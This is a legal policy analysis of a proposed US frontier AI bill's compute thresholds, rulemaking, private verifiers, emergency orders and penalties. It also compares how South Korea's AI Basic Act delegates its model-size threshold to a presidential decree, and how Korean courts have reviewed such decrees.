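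The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by the same two members. That draft used a revenue threshold of $500 million and would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. The July bill blocks state rules only on outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes it as still "a visibility bill at heart" because most of its duties concern disclosure.

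The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register |
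| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier |

### The compute threshold

Writing the 10^26 threshold into the statute protects the agency from the kind of challenge that would defeat the hypothetical agency's extension to smaller models. No official has to interpret "frontier model", so courts have little to reinterpret under *Loper Bright*. Congress itself has also decided which models the law covers, which helps against a nondelegation challenge.

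The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security detailed guidance on when to raise the threshold. The threshold should cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation. This guidance easily satisfies the intelligible principle requirement. A decision to raise the threshold would also be hard to challenge in court, because it frees companies from duties and a worried member of the public may lack standing.

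The weakness is that the Under Secretary cannot lower the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2027, and tests show that it gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The law covers this model. By 2029, better methods let a second company reach the same test results with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is half the threshold.

If the second company has trained nothing larger, it has no obligations to the government under the bill. It does not have to publish a report on the model or tell the Under Secretary if someone steals the weights. The Secretary of Commerce cannot issue an emergency order against the model either, because that power covers only frontier models. The Under Secretary could point out that the bill's criteria now favor a threshold of about 5 × 10^25. But the bill authorizes only an "increase", and the mandatory review every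 two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. A court would have found this limit clear even under Chevron.

Further training could still bring the second company's model under the law. For example, adding 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would raise its total to 1.1 × 10^26. An emergency order against the first company's model would also apply to any later model trained largely on that model's outputs, whatever the later model's size. But the order binds only the first company, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not bind an independent rival.

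States might be unable to fill the gap because the clause that blocks state rules refers to "an AI model", not only to frontier models. A state could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so a state law about smaller models addresses a different risk. Both readings are plausible, and a court would have to choose between them.

An increase might also be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later decided this was a mistake, repealing the regulation would restore the 10^26 threshold. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, but a developer would argue that the power to raise the threshold does not include the power to lower it.

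The July text also has a smaller problem. Section 2 numbers its definitions, but the clause on thresholds refers to lettered subsections that do not exist. The letters match the order of the definitions (l is the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is the twelfth term), so a court would almost certainly correct the error. Such errors are riskier for a bill that relies on exact wording than for one that relies on a general purpose.

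### The rules due within 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to finish three sets of rules. The rules would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, govern the licensing of private verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The Act would expressly delegate the authority to write all three, so under *Loper Bright* a court should respect the Under Secretary's choices within the limits Congress set.

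The bill requires notice and comment for all of these rules, with no expedited procedure. That protects the rules from procedural challenges but makes the deadline hard to meet. The White House reviews and public comment period that Mark and Scher describe can alone take eight months (about 240 days). Courts do not usually treat a missed deadline as ending an agency's power, so a late rule would still be valid. A rushed rule would be more vulnerable to arbitrary-and-capricious review because the Under Secretary would have less time to answer comments and explain the choices made.

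It is unclear how demanding the minimum requirements could be. Section 4 requires a framework to include information about how the developer identifies its own risk thresholds, tests its models, protects their weights and decides whether to release them. Suppose the Under Secretary issued a rule that no framework may allow the release of a model that raises a novice's success rate at a dangerous task above 15 percent. The agency would note that its rules must address the items in section 4 "at a minimum", which suggests they can go further. Developers would answer that power over the contents of a safety plan does not include power to set safety limits for models, and they would also invoke the major questions doctrine. The developers have the better argument, because section 4 refers to thresholds that the developer uses.

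The bill also has an enforcement gap. The sponsors' summary describes frameworks as conforming to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but section 4 never mentions those requirements, and its penalty clause covers violations of section 4, not of the regulations. A developer whose framework met section 4 but not the regulations could therefore argue that it owed no penalty. The government could reasonably reply that Congress is unlikely to have ordered "minimum requirements" that nobody had to meet, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

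*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the Under Secretary's office rests on a single line in the definitions, which lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary. Under the Constitution, a department head can appoint an officer without the Senate's consent only if the officer is an "inferior" one, whose work is directed by a superior. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for a panel on preventive healthcare because the health secretary could remove its members at will and review their decisions. The Under Secretary would probably qualify for the same reasons, though the bill would be safer if it expressly let the Secretary review the Under Secretary's rules.

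The bill authorizes no budget for the office apart from a registration fee "sufficient to offset" the cost of registering large developers. The Supreme Court relied partly on the word "sufficient" when it upheld the telephone subsidy in *Consumers' Research*, but this fee would not pay for the staff who write the rules and respond to public comments. An office without experts would struggle to compile a record that would withstand judicial review.

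### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

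This definition sets part of the limit that the Supreme Court had to supply for OSHA in the Benzene decision. Congress would have decided how large a harm must be, so a court would have less reason to invent a limit. The words "foreseeable" and "material" still leave open how likely the harm must be. Many smaller incidents would not count, even if together they killed thousands of people.

The standard for safety measures is more unusual. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This gives an agency much more guidance than the "public interest" standards the Court has upheld, so a nondelegation challenge would probably fail.

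But the standard may permit a lot of danger. In the earlier example, a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If an official values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes if it brings $20 billion a year in benefits. It would still pass if the chance of the attack rose to 19 percent, since the expected loss would then be $19 billion. An official could give extra weight to very large disasters, but the bill does not require this, and a developer would argue that multiplying probability by magnitude is the natural reading.

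An official could not easily demand even cheap additional safeguards for such a model, because the bill's only test is whether the benefits exceed the risk. The developer would also supply most of the benefit estimates. A court would probably defer to reasonable forecasts, but it would decide for itself whether "anticipated benefits" include, for example, profits or military advantage.

The bill sets no penalty for failing the benefit-risk standard itself, although the government can seek fines from a very large developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies the verifier access or fails to file reports. The lack of a penalty makes a constitutional challenge less likely, but it also limits what the standard can achieve.

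### Licensed private verifiers

Very large developers must hire an "independent verification organization", which the Under Secretary licenses. The verifier proposes its own tests and methods when it applies for a license. It assesses the developer's framework and practices at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

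The constitutional risk of giving public power to private bodies is small here, because verifiers advise and report while officials issue the orders. The arrangement is more vulnerable to legal challenge if the Under Secretary approves verifiers' methods without examining them. The bill requires a finding that every part of an applicant's plan is adequate, and a developer unhappy with its verifier could challenge that finding as arbitrary.

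Supporters see verifiers as the bill's way of keeping up with rapid change. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026), in a document on the June draft, called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". A verifier can change a test without notice and comment, but it cannot change which models the law covers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, is less confident. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no independent market for verification exists yet, and argues that the government should do this work first and hand it over gradually. The bill's timetable supports the concern. Developers' duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take clients, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a license. If the licensing rules took the full 180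 days and the first license another three months, the duty would begin about 21 months after enactment.

### Emergency orders

The bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the bill grants this power explicitly, it should satisfy even Justice Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine. Each order must identify a developer and a model, so the Secretary could not halt all training runs of a certain size, as the hypothetical agency tried to do, without making a case against each developer.

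| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, after notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent |
| By day 10 | The developer may ask for a hearing |
| Within 30 days of that request | The Secretary must decide, after showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
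| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the order must also come with a technical assessment that uses them. These requirements would give the government a record to defend. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. The court applies arbitrary-and-capricious review and checks whether the order follows the law.

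Courts cannot review a provisional order on those grounds until a final one replaces it. If the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and let the order lapse, no court could decide whether the evidence had supported it. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days can be a large part of a model's commercial life.

The developer could still bring constitutional claims, probably arguing that the government had taken its property without due process. Precedent favors the government. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court let officials seize allegedly mislabeled food supplements before any hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed a bank officer's suspension to last up to 90 days before a decision. But the owner in *Ewing* was certain to get a court hearing later, and a developer under a lapsed provisional order would not be.

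The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" causes another problem. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, but not the harm, to be present or impending. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary suspend any model that presents a foreseeable and material risk today, even if the disaster might be ten years away. Developers would argue that "imminent" means the harm must be near, and a court worried about so large a power would probably agree. Congress could settle the matter by defining how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

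The bill also leaves it unclear when the power begins. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company has completed 4 × 10^25 operations of a planned run of 5 × 10^26 when the model starts attacking outside computers. The company would argue that no frontier model exists yet. The Secretary would answer that the bill covers the "development" of a frontier model, which has to include the time before it is finished. The Secretary's reading fits the word "development" better, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide the question, possibly during the emergency.

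Section 8 of the bill also tries to stop the government from using older statutes for the same purpose. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Had the bill been law, Commerce could not have used an export letter against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on that ground. It could have cited another national security ground, but litigation would then have focused on the government's real reason. Because Section 8 protects only frontier models, the government would have more freedom to use older statutes against the 5 × 10^25 model than against a larger one.

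### *Jarkesy* and the right to a jury

Under the bill, a developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, at $1 million a day. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. After *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the validity of such penalties depends partly on who imposes them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It tried the case before one of its own administrative judges, without a jury, and ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a money penalty meant to punish is the kind of remedy that courts of law traditionally imposed, and that the charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim.

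The Court has allowed Congress to assign some matters to agencies without a jury trial. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), it let OSHA fine employers this way because Congress had created safety duties unknown to the common law. Roberts distinguished that case in *Jarkesy* without overruling it. An AI agency that imposed its own fines could try to rely on *Atlas Roofing* for late incident reports, since the duty to file them would be new. It would have much more trouble relying on the case to enforce the FRONTIER Act's ban on knowingly false statements, which closely resembles a ban on fraud.

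The bill mostly avoids the problem because neither the Under Secretary nor the Secretary imposes fines. Instead, the Attorney General or the attorney general of a state that chooses to take part must sue. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a defendant in a federal suit for civil penalties can have a jury decide liability, while a judge may set the amount. The bill also avoids a delegation problem because it does not let officials choose between an agency's own judges and a court. An appeals court had ruled for Jarkesy partly because Congress gave the agency that choice without any guidance, a point the Supreme Court did not decide.

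An emergency suspension does not itself raise the *Jarkesy* problem, because it is meant to prevent harm and does not collect money. But in a later suit for penalties, the developer could not challenge the validity of a final order. A jury would decide only whether the developer had disobeyed it.

That limit is riskier in a criminal case. A person who willfully violates an emergency order faces up to 10 years in prison, even if the order is provisional and no court has reviewed it. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that when an agency's decision is a critical part of a crime, the defendant must have had some meaningful chance of court review. Congress could remove this weakness by letting defendants challenge a provisional order at trial.

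### Three ways to keep a definition current

Legislators have proposed at least three ways to update the definition of a frontier model. They differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

| Method | Example | Could it reach the model at 5 × 10^25? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress fixes the number and an agency adjusts it | FRONTIER Act (2026) | No, because the agency can only raise the number | Fails if smaller models become dangerous |
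| The agency sets the definition | 2026 bill on AI incident reporting | Yes, by regulation | Needs clear limits and good evidence |
| The agency recommends changes to Congress | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Only if Congress passes a new law | Very slow |

Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues in both parties introduced the 2024 bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended. Its method carries almost no risk under the nondelegation or major questions doctrines, because an official who can only recommend a change cannot change the law. The September 2025 bill used a similar method, letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition that Congress would approve by joint resolution. Such a resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President. Congress cannot let one chamber decide alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that changing legal rights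 requires the full legislative process.

Letting the agency set the definition is faster, but it could still take two years. The Department of Transportation gave a year and a half as the average time to make a rule, and the FRONTIER Act requires another 180 days before a new threshold takes effect. If the computing needed for a given skill halves each year, a model that needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations when the agency began would need less than 4 × 10^25 when the rule took effect. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would already be too high to cover that model.

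The agency would therefore do better to define some models by what they can do, or to set a compute threshold that leaves room for further progress. The agency would need evidence for either choice. A capability test covers small but dangerous models immediately, though a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has run the test. A compute threshold is easier to apply because a developer can calculate the total in advance.

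### Proposals for stronger powers

Some proposals would give officials more power than the FRONTIER Act would. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act would block other emergency powers over frontier models unless the law granting them expressly referred to that Act.

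In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have the power to block risky training. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Congress could write the waiting period as a fixed number of days, leaving an agency little discretion over its length. The agency would still need a definition of "much stronger". The power to block training would need more careful drafting. A major questions objection would be weak if the statute named the power, but the word "risky" would give officials almost no guidance on which runs to block. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk could supply a limit, but Congress would have to drop or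 loosen the requirement of imminence, since the purpose of blocking a run is to act before the model exists.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set safety standards and never lower them. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold can change only in ways that cover fewer models. ARI would also keep an emergency power, subject to prompt court review, for threats that develop faster than the standards.

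A rule prohibiting the regulator from ever lowering standards would also raise a legal problem. The regulator might have to keep a required test even after new evidence showed that it did not work, and a developer could argue that this was arbitrary. Congress could let the regulator replace a test with one that gives at least as much protection.

### The case for narrow drafting

Supporters of narrow drafting want the people who choose the rules to be accountable to voters. If Congress sets the threshold at 10^26, voters know whom to blame, and no president can widen the law to punish a company. That limit on presidential power matters more now that the President can remove the heads of almost any regulator.

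They also value predictability, since a company planning a billion-dollar training run can calculate in advance whether the law covers it. The Office of Jay Obernolte argues that tying coverage to large AI investments spares smaller companies from federal paperwork. A fixed number is also easier to defend in court than discretionary wording, which developers can challenge.

Critics reply that accountability works badly when Congress lets a law go out of date. The dangerous 5 × 10^25 model would fall outside the law without any member having to vote to exempt it, and each chamber could blame the other. A clear threshold also makes it easy for developers to avoid the law by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

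Supporters can fairly answer that few companies would accept a weaker model just to avoid publishing a report. Companies would have more reason to avoid heavier duties, such as giving a verifier access to everything, but those duties apply only to companies with billions in revenue, which will probably train larger models anyway. Efficient newcomers are therefore a more serious gap in coverage than deliberate avoidance.

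### The case for express delegation or restored deference

Critics mainly argue that Congress cannot keep pace with AI, and the FRONTIER Act's history gives them some evidence. The Act appeared as a draft in June, a different bill in July and a summary of another version in November. Within a month of the bill's introduction, one sponsor wanted to add language on containment. Supporters could say these changes show legislators responding quickly, but revising a draft is much easier than amending a law, and none of these versions has passed either chamber.

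Some critics would restore deference for all agencies. The Stop Corporate Capture Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced in the House and Senator Elizabeth Warren in the Senate, would write Chevron deference into statute. Many Republicans have wanted courts to decide legal questions without deference, and in 2023 the House passed the Separation of Powers Restoration Act, which would have required them to. *Loper Bright* did much the same a year later.

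Restored deference would help an AI agency interpret words such as "material", "imminent" and "development". It would not help the agency reach the model at 5 × 10^25, because the 10^26 threshold is not ambiguous. Supporters of narrow drafting add that deference makes planning harder by letting each administration change the law's meaning. They also argue that a court might find a deference statute unconstitutional for the reasons Justice Thomas gave. Critics answer that agencies must explain changes in interpretation, and that waiting years for a judge to interpret "imminent" also leaves the law unpredictable.

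An express delegation is the better remedy for an outdated threshold because it addresses the actual problem and carries less constitutional risk. Opponents worry that a power to define "frontier model" would let an agency regulate any software it liked. That is a good objection to an unlimited delegation, but it is much weaker against a clause that lets the Under Secretary lower the threshold no lower than 10^25, and only after finding that models at the new level match the dangerous capabilities of models the law already covers.

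Such a clause would cover the 5 × 10^25 model while exempting most university and small-company models. It would also fit the distinction between Congress choosing the policy and an official finding facts, which even Gorsuch accepts. The argument for narrow drafting is stronger for drastic powers, such as suspending a model or blocking a training run, because a mistaken order could do great damage within days and courts are most likely to require clear words from Congress for such powers.

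ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill blocks state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The first objection bears directly on the dispute over narrow drafting, because an outdated federal threshold would do less harm if states could regulate models below it while Congress or the agency caught up. Under the July text, a developer could argue that states lost that power on the day the bill became law, a year before most of the federal duties began.

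## South Korea: the AI Basic Act, its decree and the courts

South Korea already delegates in the way that critics of the FRONTIER Act's fixed threshold want. Its AI Basic Act, officially a framework act for developing AI and building trust in it, sets duties for developers of very large models but lets the government decide how large a model must be for those duties to apply. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a presidential decree that fills in many of its details.

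Korean courts defer less to the decrees that follow framework acts than is commonly claimed. They uphold many decrees, but the Constitution limits what a decree may contain, and courts have struck down decrees on subjects as different as trade unions and online newspapers.

### What the Act leaves to the decree

The Act has more than 40 articles, according to KLRI (2026), the research institute that translates Korean statutes into English. The longest chapter, with 17 articles, promotes AI technology and industry, for example through data centers and support for small firms. The main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36. The table shows which rules are in the Act and which are in the decree, using figures from the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

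| Subject | What the Act decides | What the decree adds |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Ten areas of use, and duties on risk management, explanation, user protection and human supervision | Any further areas; which measures a company must publish; records kept for five years |
| Transparency | Companies must tell users about high-impact or generative AI and label generated content | Methods of labeling; exceptions for obvious or purely internal use |
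| Safety of the largest models | Developers must manage risks and report the results, if training computation exceeds a threshold | A threshold of 10^26 operations and two further conditions |
| Foreign companies | Some must appoint a representative in Korea | Revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users |

The ten areas of high-impact AI include drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. In the translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list ends with a general clause covering other areas with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". The government can therefore extend the duties for high-impact AI to a new field without returning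 to the National Assembly.

A company must decide before launch whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the government thought in January that no domestic service yet qualified, though highly automated vehicles might later. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported in July that companies were still worried about the criteria.

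Article 32 lists the duties of developers of the largest models but does not set the computing threshold at which those duties apply. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and send the results to the Minister. The decree applies these duties only to models that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, use cutting-edge technology, and are likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly.

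The "cutting-edge" condition could partly solve the problem of outdated thresholds, because ordinary models that pass 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper would fall outside the rule without any amendment. However, a developer cannot tell from the operation count alone whether the law covers its model.

Ministry notices form a third layer of rules below the Act and the decree. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that sets deadlines for safety reports. A developer would have to report within three months of confirming that the rule covers its model, within one month of a major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. Draft guidelines offered several ways to measure training computation, including theoretical estimates.

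### Penalties and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that fines apply to companies that fail to notify users about high-impact or generative AI, do not appoint a required representative, or disobey an order from the Minister. A developer that ignores Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys the Minister's order to stop or correct the violation.

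The Minister probably could not use such an order to take a dangerous model offline. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the articles on the largest models and on high-impact AI do not mention a shutdown capability. An order must also respond to a violation of the Act. If a developer had assessed a model's risks properly and the model was still dangerous, the Minister would have little to order the developer to correct.

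The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. During that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. But Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties, so companies are already legally required to comply.

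### What the Constitution allows a decree to do

Article 75 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (KLRI, 1987) lets the President issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates "with the scope specifically defined" and on matters necessary to enforce statutes. Article 95 lets the Prime Minister and ministers issue ordinances under powers delegated by statute or presidential decree, or on their own authority. Ordinances issued on their own authority can cover only how to carry out a law and cannot create new duties. Article 37(2) allows the state to restrict rights only by statute and only when necessary for security, order or public welfare.

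The Constitutional Court applies Article 75 as a test of predictability, under which anyone who reads the statute should be able to foresee the outline of what the decree will contain. Judges read the delegating clause together with the rest of the statute, so a clause that looks vague on its own can pass if the surrounding articles make its purpose clear.

The Court applies the test most strictly to crimes and taxes, and more loosely to benefits. It also relaxes the test for subjects that vary widely or change often, because the National Assembly cannot keep rewriting a statute to follow them. In principle, even the relaxed test is stricter than the US intelligible-principle test, which a phrase as general as "public interest" can satisfy.

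Changing technology does not justify every vague law, though. In 2002 the Court struck down a statute that banned online content harmful to "public peace and order" or good morals, along with the provision that let a decree define such content. The case began when a user's account was suspended over a post criticizing the president after a naval clash. The justices found that nobody could predict from the statute's words which content the decree would forbid. Although the internet was changing quickly, the law needed to be more precise because it restricted speech.

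A second rule is that the National Assembly must decide essential matters itself. The Court added this to the principle of statutory reservation, under which a restriction of rights needs a basis in a statute. An early case, from 1991, concerned a statute that made middle school compulsory but left it to a decree to introduce this in stages, starting with islands and remote areas. The Court held that the National Assembly had to decide whether middle school was compulsory and for how many years, but could leave details such as the timing and order of its introduction to the government.

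A decree can also be invalid because it departs from a valid delegation. The Supreme Court checks whether the decree only fills in the statute's terms, or expands or narrows them so much that it amounts to new legislation.

### Two courts and two routes

Under Article 107 of Korea's Constitution, a trial court refers the question of whether a statute is constitutional to the Constitutional Court if the trial depends on the answer. The ordinary courts decide whether a decree is constitutional or lawful when a trial depends on that question, and the Supreme Court has the final say.

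In practice the two courts overlap, because the Constitutional Court also accepts complaints from people whose rights a decree directly infringes. It first did this in 1990, in a case about the examination for judicial scriveners, legal professionals who prepare court documents. A statute provided for the examination, but a Supreme Court rule let officials hold it only when they saw a need for more scriveners. The court administration argued that Article 107 left review of such rules to the Supreme Court, but the Constitutional Court took the case and struck down the rule.

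Upholding a complaint takes six of the nine justices, which makes a decree harder to overturn even when the justices show no deference.

An AI developer could file a constitutional complaint soon after the decree began to affect it, or wait for a corrective order and challenge it in an administrative court. Challenging the order would let the developer contest the decree and the statute in the same case, although the trial court would have to refer any serious doubt about the statute's constitutionality to the Constitutional Court. If the trial court refused, the developer could take the question there directly.

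### The broadcasting-fee cases

The leading case on essential matters concerned the monthly fee of 2,500 won that television owners pay to KBS, the public broadcaster. The statute let the KBS board set the amount with a minister's approval and gave the National Assembly no role. In May 1999 the Constitutional Court held this unconstitutional. A fee that almost every household had to pay affected people's property, and it affected the freedom of broadcasting because KBS depended on the money. The legislature therefore had to decide the amount or take part in deciding it.

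The Court left the old provision in force until the end of the year so that KBS would not lose its income. A new statute then required the National Assembly to approve the amount of the fee. The Constitutional Court upheld this system in the *Television Broadcast Receiving Fees Case* (2008). It also held that who collects the fee was not an essential matter, so the statute could let KBS entrust collection to someone else.

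KBS had been collecting the fee through the electricity company, which added it to household power bills. In July 2023 the government amended a presidential decree to forbid combined billing. Fearing that many people would stop paying, KBS filed a complaint. It argued that the government had allowed only 10 days for public comment, when the normal minimum is 40. It also objected that only two commissioners had approved the change, though the broadcasting commission should have had five.

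On 30 May 2024 the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint by six votes to three. The majority treated the billing method as a detail that did not need to be in the statute, and thought the change would not damage KBS's finances enough to stop it from doing its job. It also found nothing unlawful in the procedure. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules "KBS Subscription Fee and Electricity Bill Separate Collection"* reports that the three dissenters thought the decree violated statutory reservation, and two of them also objected to the procedure.

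This decision is good evidence of deference. The majority accepted a rushed process for a change that threatened the income of a broadcaster that reports on the government. But the majority did not abandon the 1999 rule, which concerned the amount of the fee, not how it was billed. In April 2025 the National Assembly reversed the change by overriding a presidential veto and writing combined billing into the statute, which no decree can change.

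### The climate decision

Three months after the KBS ruling, the Constitutional Court decided a greenhouse gas case involving a statute that looks more like the AI Basic Act. The statute required emissions in 2030 to be at least 35 percent below their 2018 level and required the government to set the exact figure by decree. The government chose 40 percent. Korea aimed to reach net zero by 2050, but the statute contained no numerical target for the years between 2030 and 2050.

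Young activists and other citizens complained that this left too much of the burden to the future. On 29 August 2024 the Court unanimously agreed with them about the period from 2031 to 2049. It reasoned in part that the path of emissions cuts over those years affects basic rights so much that the legislature must set at least its outline. It gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to correct the statute.

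The Court left the decree's 40 percent figure in place. It was strict about what the legislature had left out but lenient about this figure, which the government had set above the statutory minimum. Five justices also thought the government's yearly targets up to 2030 were unconstitutional because the plan had counted emissions differently at the start and the end of the period, but the targets survived because striking them down required six votes.

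### Decrees that failed in court

The clearest example of a court striking down a decree is the teachers' union case of 2020. The Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union had about 60,000 members, including nine dismissed teachers. The labor ministry objected that a union could not include dismissed teachers, and in 2013 it used a presidential decree to notify the union that it was no longer legally a union.

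The Supreme Court ruled for the union. Most of the justices held that depriving a union of its legal status restricts a basic right so severely that a statute must authorize it, and no statute did. The government's position was weaker still because the National Assembly had repealed a power to dissolve unions in 1987, and the government had put a similar power in the decree the following year. An AI regulator that used a decree to revive a power the legislature had removed would meet the same objection.

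A decree can also have a sound basis in a statute and still burden rights too heavily. In *신문 등의 진흥에 관한 법률 제2조 제2호 등 위헌확인 등* (2016), the Constitutional Court of Korea reviewed a statute that defined internet newspapers as publications that produce their own articles and publish continuously, and left further criteria to a decree. The Court upheld this delegation, partly because the government needed flexibility to respond to changes in society and technology. But it struck down the decree's increase in the minimum staff from three people to five, because the change would drive small publications out of business without doing much to improve journalism.

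The same pattern appears in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Restricting Online Media from Publishing Columns, etc. Written by Candidates* (2019). An election commission's regulation barred online media from publishing candidates' columns in the 90 days before an election. The justices would not consider the challenge to the statute it was based on, because the statute did not restrict anyone directly, but they found that the regulation limited free expression excessively.

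Other challenges have failed. In 2023 the Court voted 8–1 to reject a complaint about a decree that makes the Korea Press Foundation the sole handler of government advertising, as Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Rules "Provision for Korea Press Foundation's Exclusive Handling* reports. In May 2024 it upheld a property tax whose statute left part of the calculation, including how to count a person's homes, to a decree. Owners of several apartments had argued that this delegated too much, according to the editorial *Constitutional Court rules comprehensive real estate holding tax is constitutional*. Their defeat is significant because the Court is supposed to apply the strict version of the test to taxes.

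These are prominent cases and not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often challenges succeed. They suggest that decrees tend to survive when they settle administrative details or adjust figures, and are at more risk when they take away a right without a statutory basis or restrict speech. Korean judges interpret the statute for themselves, unlike judges applying Chevron deference. They defer more on forecasts, and Korea's Supreme Court generally respects an agency's prediction about uncertain future effects unless it is clearly unreasonable. This would help a ministry that had to predict what an AI model might do.

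### The compute threshold under these tests

A developer that wanted to overturn the 10^26 threshold would probably begin with Article 75. Article 32 of the Act makes computation the trigger but gives no number, range or criteria for choosing one. A reader in 2025 could not have known whether the decree would set the threshold at 10^23, which would have covered many companies, or 10^27, which might have covered none. In the climate case, by contrast, the statute at least set a floor of 35 percent.

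The government has a good answer, because the test requires only the outline of the decree to be predictable. Article 32 shows that the rule is for models large enough to need a safety system throughout their life. The Act deals separately with high-impact uses, so a reader could expect the compute rule to cover only a few exceptionally large models. The United States had also used 10^26 in its 2023 executive order, so the figure was an obvious candidate. Computing power is a technical subject that changes quickly, so the Court would probably apply the relaxed test, as it did for internet newspapers.

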